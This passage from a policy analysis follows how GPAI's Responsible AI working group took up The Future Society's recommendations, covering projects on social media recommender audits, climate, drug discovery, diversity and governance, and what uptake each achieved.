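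GPAI also acknowledged in the working group's own report that it had chosen themes that members "are interested in and are willing to explore". This is a practical way to organise volunteers, who are unlikely to work hard on subjects that don't interest them. But it differs from the method in the first recommendation, and the group never publicly compared its themes with alternatives.

### The working group's answer

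In its November 2020 report, the group took one main recommendation from each of the three areas it favoured: the committees on pressing issues, the governance committee, and good practices on diversity. In GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2020), a short summary for the summit, the group promised "as many as five" committees in the first half of 2021.

The group dropped biodiversity from the climate committee's remit. It kept "transparency" in the social media committee's name, but the description no longer mentioned pressing companies for openness or studying their recommender systems. Although diversity was one of the three favoured areas, GPAI put it off to the "medium and long term".

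The group kept part of the area on measurement. The governance committee could work on certification, assessment and audits, using metrics such as safety and fairness. But the group left out the international agreement on definitions and measurements without giving a reason. Such an agreement would have been awkward for GPAI anyway, because the United States had joined on the understanding that GPAI would not set standards.

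Other bodies have since built parts of what The Future Society proposed. The OECD has a scheme for classifying AI systems, which The Future Society had advised GPAI to draw on while it was still a draft, and the G7's Hiroshima process has company reports. The scheme helps governments compare systems, and the reports describe what developers do, but neither measures what AI has done for health or poverty. Energy use, one of the proposed metrics, did come up again at GPAI, whose *Responsible AI* page lists a November 2022 report on measuring the environmental impacts of AI.

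### Safety and more advanced AI

The Future Society included safety and robustness among the governance committee's aims. Two of the metrics it proposed also resemble topics in technical AI safety research. One is whether a system avoids "corner solutions", extreme answers that score well on a stated goal while neglecting everything else. The other is how safely a system can explore a problem, which matters when it learns by trial and error.

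None of the committees The Future Society proposed was to work on the risks from more advanced AI, although expertise was available from Stuart Russell and others, and two entries on the shortlist offered places to start. One was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities. Its programme on safety-critical AI had advised companies on advanced language models. The entry lists the split between people with near-term and long-term concerns among the obstacles to the Partnership's work. The other entry, on the Asilomar AI Principles, describes longer-term issues as "extremely crucial" and says that other sets of principles leave them aside or actively avoid them.

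Neither The Future Society nor the working group explained the omission, but their criteria for choosing subjects probably contributed to it. GPAI wanted themes connected to the SDGs, and none of the 17 goals is about the dangers of AI. The feasibility factor is also about whether AI can help solve a problem, which is an odd test for a problem that AI might cause. But these criteria did not rule the subject out. Social media also involved harm from AI, and the group fitted it under the goal on peace, justice and strong institutions. It could have made a similar case for advanced AI, and it was free to consider "other key objectives" besides the SDGs.

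GPAI's experts took up the subject later, in a report on the trustworthiness of AI models that called for safety to be an intrinsic requirement of AI systems rather than an optional goal (GPAI, 2025). By then Bengio was leading the International AI Safety Report, outside GPAI.

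## What GPAI did with the recommendations

After GPAI's first summit in December 2020, its working group set up all five proposed committees, on social media, climate, drug discovery, education and governance. Only two, climate and social media, got their own projects in 2021. GPAI records that the experts chose them after talks with its Steering Committee and Council. Drug discovery went ahead as a third project, shared with a subgroup that GPAI had created in July 2020 to work on the pandemic. The climate committee's name again included biodiversity, which the group had cut from the committee's remit in 2020.

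By 2022 GPAI had something like the regular process for choosing priorities that The Future Society had recommended. The Council named three priorities: climate and biodiversity, health, and human rights. The experts spent January to April drafting projects to match. The project criteria listed in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* included practicality, scalability and fit with the Council's priorities, but not urgency. The main difference from The Future Society's design was that governments picked the subjects and the experts then looked for projects to fit.

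### Why social media needed experiments

A recommender system learns from what users click on, but it also influences what they click on next. In simulations, this feedback can narrow the range of content users see. It is much less clear whether real platforms move people towards harmful content in this way. In a report for GPAI, *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence and found that studies had conflicting results.

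Ledwich and Zaitsev, for example, classified 800 political YouTube channels and found that recommendations tended to lead away from radical content. But they only saw YouTube's recommendations to an anonymous account with no viewing history, so they could not test whether the system learned a person's tastes and recommended more of the same. Whittaker and colleagues avoided this problem by using automated accounts that built up a history. After two weeks, YouTube recommended significantly more far-right material to an account that had favoured it than to a neutral or an inactive one. They found no such effect on Reddit or Gab. However, automated accounts may not behave like people.

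Logging volunteers' browsing has a different problem, because people being radicalised are less likely to volunteer, even for money. Comparisons of whole populations cannot easily separate a platform's effect from everything else happening in a country.

Knott and colleagues' main objection to all these methods is that outsiders cannot change a platform's recommender system and see what happens, so they cannot find out what effects it has. Companies constantly run such experiments. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of the system and compares what they do, usually to learn which version keeps them more engaged. Knott and colleagues proposed adding measures of harmful content to tests that a company was already running on users in New Zealand, who would notice no difference. The company could also apply the measures to simulated tests on stored data.

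They chose terrorist and violent extremist content because companies and governments were already cooperating on it. After a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, New Zealand helped start the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments by governments and technology companies to eliminate such content online. By 2021 the companies had promised to help design a way for outsiders to find out whether their algorithms amplified this content.

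### What to measure

Knott and colleagues considered two kinds of measure. The first, an "endpoint" measure, counts direct contact with terrorist content, such as searches for it. This is clearly relevant, but the behaviour is rare. If one user in 10,000 searched for such content during a test, two groups of 500,000 users would each contain about 50 people who did. The test could then reliably detect a difference only if one version of the system raised that number by around 60%. Knott and colleagues expected the real differences to be very small.

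A "pathway" measure covers milder behaviour, such as viewing posts that fall just short of a platform's ban. Alternatively, software could rate everything that users engage with from 0 (unrelated to terrorism) to 1 (terrorist content). This gives data on every user, but it is hard to know what it means for terrorism if one group averages 0.2 and another 0.1. Knott and colleagues suggested two checks:

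- **Prediction.** The company could look back through its logs at users who did end up engaging with terrorist content, and estimate how well their earlier behaviour predicted it.
- **Extrapolation.** If a system moves people by the same amount from several different starting points on the scale, it may do so near the extreme end too.

The second check is the weaker one, since there would be least data at the extreme end, where the answer matters most.

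The design has other limits. Comparing two versions shows which is worse, but not how much harm recommendations do overall, unless one version is close to neutral, such as a chronological feed. Users in different groups can also influence each other by sharing posts, which would make the comparison less reliable than Knott and colleagues suggest. It would still have been much better evidence than outsiders could get on their own.

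A researcher would work inside the company under a non-disclosure agreement and vouch for a published paper. The two sides would agree in advance on the paper's methods and the form of its results, which would make an unwelcome finding harder to suppress. The paper would disclose effects on groups of users, but nothing about individuals or the design of the algorithm.

### Asking the people who are targeted

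The project's other half was about who should define harmful content. Knott and colleagues argued that communities in each country should take the lead, and that those who suffer most from online hate should have the most say. In June 2021 the team held a first meeting with Māori, Pasifika, faith, refugee and migrant groups, civil society and government officials, and paid for participants' travel and accommodation.

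Many participants said they had already answered government consultations and attended workshops over three or four years, often unpaid, and that each one had started from scratch. The team responded by collecting four years of published submissions to see who had already been asked and what they had said. This usefully corrected The Future Society's advice on inclusion, which was mainly to invite more people to contribute. Some of those people had already contributed repeatedly and seen little come of it.

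The later work on definitions moved to India. A December 2023 report examined political hate speech during two elections there and proposed using semi-public collections of examples, rather than private ones, to train the software that platforms use to detect harmful content. GPAI published an update on the pilot in November 2024.

### Which companies took part

New Zealand's government approached one company, which Knott and colleagues did not name. The company's engineers had a promising first meeting with the team in 2021. GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2025), written in November 2022 and reposted later, covers further discussions with Twitter, governments and an industry forum on terrorism.

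In September 2022 the Christchurch Call announced an Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. The partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Microsoft's *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022) confirmed that it was joining, and OpenMined put its pledge at $500,000. Vijaya Gadde, then Twitter's head of legal and policy, told RNZ (2022) that the work could give the policy debate "a far more robust evidence base". Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed her.

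Outside researchers did eventually gain access to recommender systems, but at other platforms. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that they audited those at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and at the video site Dailymotion. One tool let them analyse data without seeing it directly, and another protected individual users' privacy in the results. A project summary published by the Paris Peace Forum, *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025), calls this the first system of its kind on multiple social media platforms.

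This is the best evidence of company uptake in any of the projects, but the audits mainly demonstrated that outsiders could work with company data safely. Besides access to data, the experiment that Knott and colleagues wanted requires someone to vary the recommender system and measure users' contact with extremist content. OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* lists the group's publications up to November 2024 and includes no report of such an experiment in New Zealand. CEIMIA's *Governance and Human Rights* says only that the attempt to run a pilot "manifested some challenges".

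GPAI's share of the credit is also uncertain. Its annual report says the project "successfully pushed for" pilots at the Christchurch Call. However, companies had agreed to review their algorithms when they joined the Call in 2019, before GPAI existed. GPAI probably made that vague commitment more specific.

The experts learned from the negotiations that voluntary access is slow partly because companies mostly sent lawyers and policy staff to discuss technical questions. GPAI therefore advised bringing in engineers at once, without waiting for privacy tools, and having an independent regulator coordinate future pilots. The project then turned to the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law with audit and transparency requirements for large platforms. This was a reasonable change, since a legal duty does not depend on a company's goodwill or on who owns it.

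### AI-generated content and the EU's AI Act

The social media team also worked on generative AI. In *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to provide a way to detect a model's output before releasing the model. Knott and his co-authors argued in a follow-up paper that media and web search companies would then have new duties to use these detectors.

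GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI* claims that the team's work in 2023 was "influential in the development of the EU AI Act" and the G7's Hiroshima process. Article 50 of the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, resembles the team's proposal. It requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The timing also fits, since the proposal came out in July 2023, while negotiators were still working on the Act.

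But GPAI does not name a provision that the team changed or an official who used its work. The idea was also widespread by then. In the same month, leading American AI companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar ways of identifying AI-generated content. GPAI's experts may have helped make the case in Brussels, but the claim that they did comes from GPAI itself.

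### Climate and biodiversity

Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe led the climate project. Miailhe, formally an observer in the working group rather than a member, had directed the research for the report that recommended a climate committee. His involvement probably helped with continuity, but it also makes the project weak evidence that the report persuaded anyone new.

OECD's *GPAI's Responsible AI Working Group work in 2021* (2021) invited bids to write a climate roadmap by 18 June 2021. Two specialist organisations, Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI and Climate, wrote it in time for that November's summit. They made three groups of recommendations to governments:

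- **Support useful applications.** Governments should pay for data, research and testing facilities, and help proven tools into regulated industries such as energy and transport. Examples of such tools include forecasting solar power and spotting deforestation from satellite images.
- **Reduce the harm.** Governments should consider the climate when they regulate, fund or buy AI. This covers the emissions from computing, but also uses of AI that raise emissions directly and indirect effects such as higher demand.
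- **Build the capacity to do both.** Officials and companies need skills, standards and ways to measure AI's effect on emissions.

The second group is the most interesting because it applies to all AI, not only to projects with a green purpose. An AI tool could use very little electricity and still increase emissions if it made a polluting activity cheaper.

In 2022 GPAI's experts worked with the OECD on how to measure AI's environmental footprint. They separated the direct effects of computing, such as its use of energy, water and raw materials, from the indirect effects of what people do with AI. The basic obstacles they found were a lack of agreed standards, a shortage of data and the difficulty of separating AI's share of a data centre's consumption from that of other computing.

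A separate report on biodiversity found that most existing AI applications help conservationists monitor nature, for instance by identifying species in photographs from camera traps. The experts thought this was useful but insufficient, because better monitoring does not by itself make governments act. They suggested also using AI to expose the financial and political causes of biodiversity loss.

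The project also wrote a self-assessment for electricity companies wanting to use AI, and promised versions for transport, agriculture and heavy industry within months. The OECD's list has no separate titles for those three versions, but it includes another report on AI readiness from November 2024. In 2023 the experts held a workshop on how to get more practical action, which had been the purpose of the roadmap.

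Governments took up some of the work. GPAI's annual report mentions "significant funding" from the United Kingdom for a catalogue of data useful for reaching net zero, and a partnership with the city of Toulouse on sustainable transport. It doesn't give the amount of funding, and it lists both under next steps. Neither amounts to a government adopting the roadmap's recommendations on regulation or procurement.

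### Drug discovery

Yoshua Bengio and Alice Oh, a computer scientist at the Korean university KAIST, led the drug discovery project. After a first study in 2021, they took their proposals to health organisations, companies and investors. The resulting list had six recommendations. Governments should:

1. fund academic research on AI for diseases that companies neglect;
2. encourage drug developers to build up their AI skills;
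3. use public procurement to help turn prototypes into industrial processes and finished drugs;
4. offer financial rewards for promising drugs when the market would not pay for clinical trials;
5. coordinate all this internationally, so that poorer countries get the technology and drugs at low prices;
6. create or fund a permanent non-profit organisation to manage the joint work.

The fourth recommendation deals with the weakness in The Future Society's case for antibiotics, which is that cheaper discovery alone would not make the finished drugs profitable.

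The people consulted were sympathetic but described serious obstacles. Investors wanted returns sooner than drug development usually provides them. Companies often had to create their own data because public data did not suit their purpose. Countries in the Global South often supplied data but saw few of the benefits. Several governments named antibiotic resistance as a priority but knew only the basics of what AI could do.

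GPAI's annual report lists the project's achievements, including the recommendations, an awareness campaign and the outline of an international initiative on antibiotics and other drugs. It does not mention any government that had adopted any of the six recommendations. The working group left the project out of its plans for 2023, and the OECD lists nothing on drug discovery after October 2022. Ending the project then made little sense given its own argument that these drugs needed long-term public commitment.

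### Education and governance

The education committee seems to have produced nothing. GPAI's 2021 report names the leaders and members of the climate and social media committees, but none for education, and the OECD's list has no publication on the subject. GPAI's experts still had "AI for Education" among their planning priorities in 2022.

The governance committee also published nothing under its own name, but work on its subject continued. For 2023 the group proposed a "procurement sandbox", a simulated environment in which public bodies could practise checking AI systems before buying them. No report on it appears in the OECD's list. In 2024 GPAI published several reports on algorithms used by governments, including case studies of public registers in Chile, the EU and the United Kingdom, and recommendations for making such algorithms more transparent. These reports were close to what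 The Future Society had wanted from the committee, though they came four years later and covered only the public sector.

### Later projects

Several newer projects matched other recommendations, though their organisers may not have had the 2020 report in mind. The pandemic subgroup, which merged into the working group in February 2022, came closest to the report's idea of helping separate initiatives coordinate. It first catalogued AI projects on COVID-19, then persuaded five modelling groups to combine their models of measures such as masks, testing and border controls, so that officials could compare policies in one place. A 2023 report presented the combined approach and recommended closer ties between modellers and decision-makers.

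The group had also suggested a "deployment challenge & fund" to help good projects grow. GPAI followed with *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions*, which studied the difficulties such projects face and tried to build an international community around them. GPAI published reports on it in 2023 and 2024, but the OECD lists nothing about a fund.

GPAI did more substantial work on diversity. For a project on gender equality and diversity, its experts reviewed research, examined existing initiatives and talked to people from marginalised groups. In November 2024 they published policy recommendations in English, French and Spanish, with a guide to applying them. This met The Future Society's call for good practices and for material in more languages.

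The working group became more diverse only slowly. By late 2022 it had grown from 30 members to 64, of whom 40% were women. Its members were based in 25 countries, but none of these were in Africa. Later members included experts from the Virtual University of Senegal and Research ICT Africa.

GPAI's experts knew that their reports were not reaching governments. In 2022 they mainly asked GPAI to strengthen the relationship between experts and governments, and they asked member states to choose projects to "adopt". The last reports did not become policy even after GPAI merged with the OECD, and they carry a notice that GPAI and OECD members had not approved them.

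| Recommendation | What GPAI did | Known uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regular process for choosing priorities | Annual plans based on the Council's priorities | Used within GPAI |
| 2. Focused committees | Created four; three led to projects, education to none | Two platforms audited in a related scheme; UK funding for climate data |
| 3. Common definitions and measurements | Proposed measures of AI's environmental footprint; no general agreement | None found |
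| 4. Method of impact assessment | Planned one for the environment; published no general method | None found |
| 5. Committee on governance | Created it; later reports on public-sector algorithms | None found |
| 6. Help initiatives coordinate | Joint pandemic modelling; project on scaling | Five modelling groups took part |
| 7. Build policymakers' skills | Policy guide and workshops; no lasting training programme | None found |
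| 8. Good practices on diversity | Recommendations and guide in 2024 | None found |
| 9. Collect wider views with bodies such as UNESCO | Meetings in New Zealand and interviews for the gender project; no large joint consultation | Not applicable |
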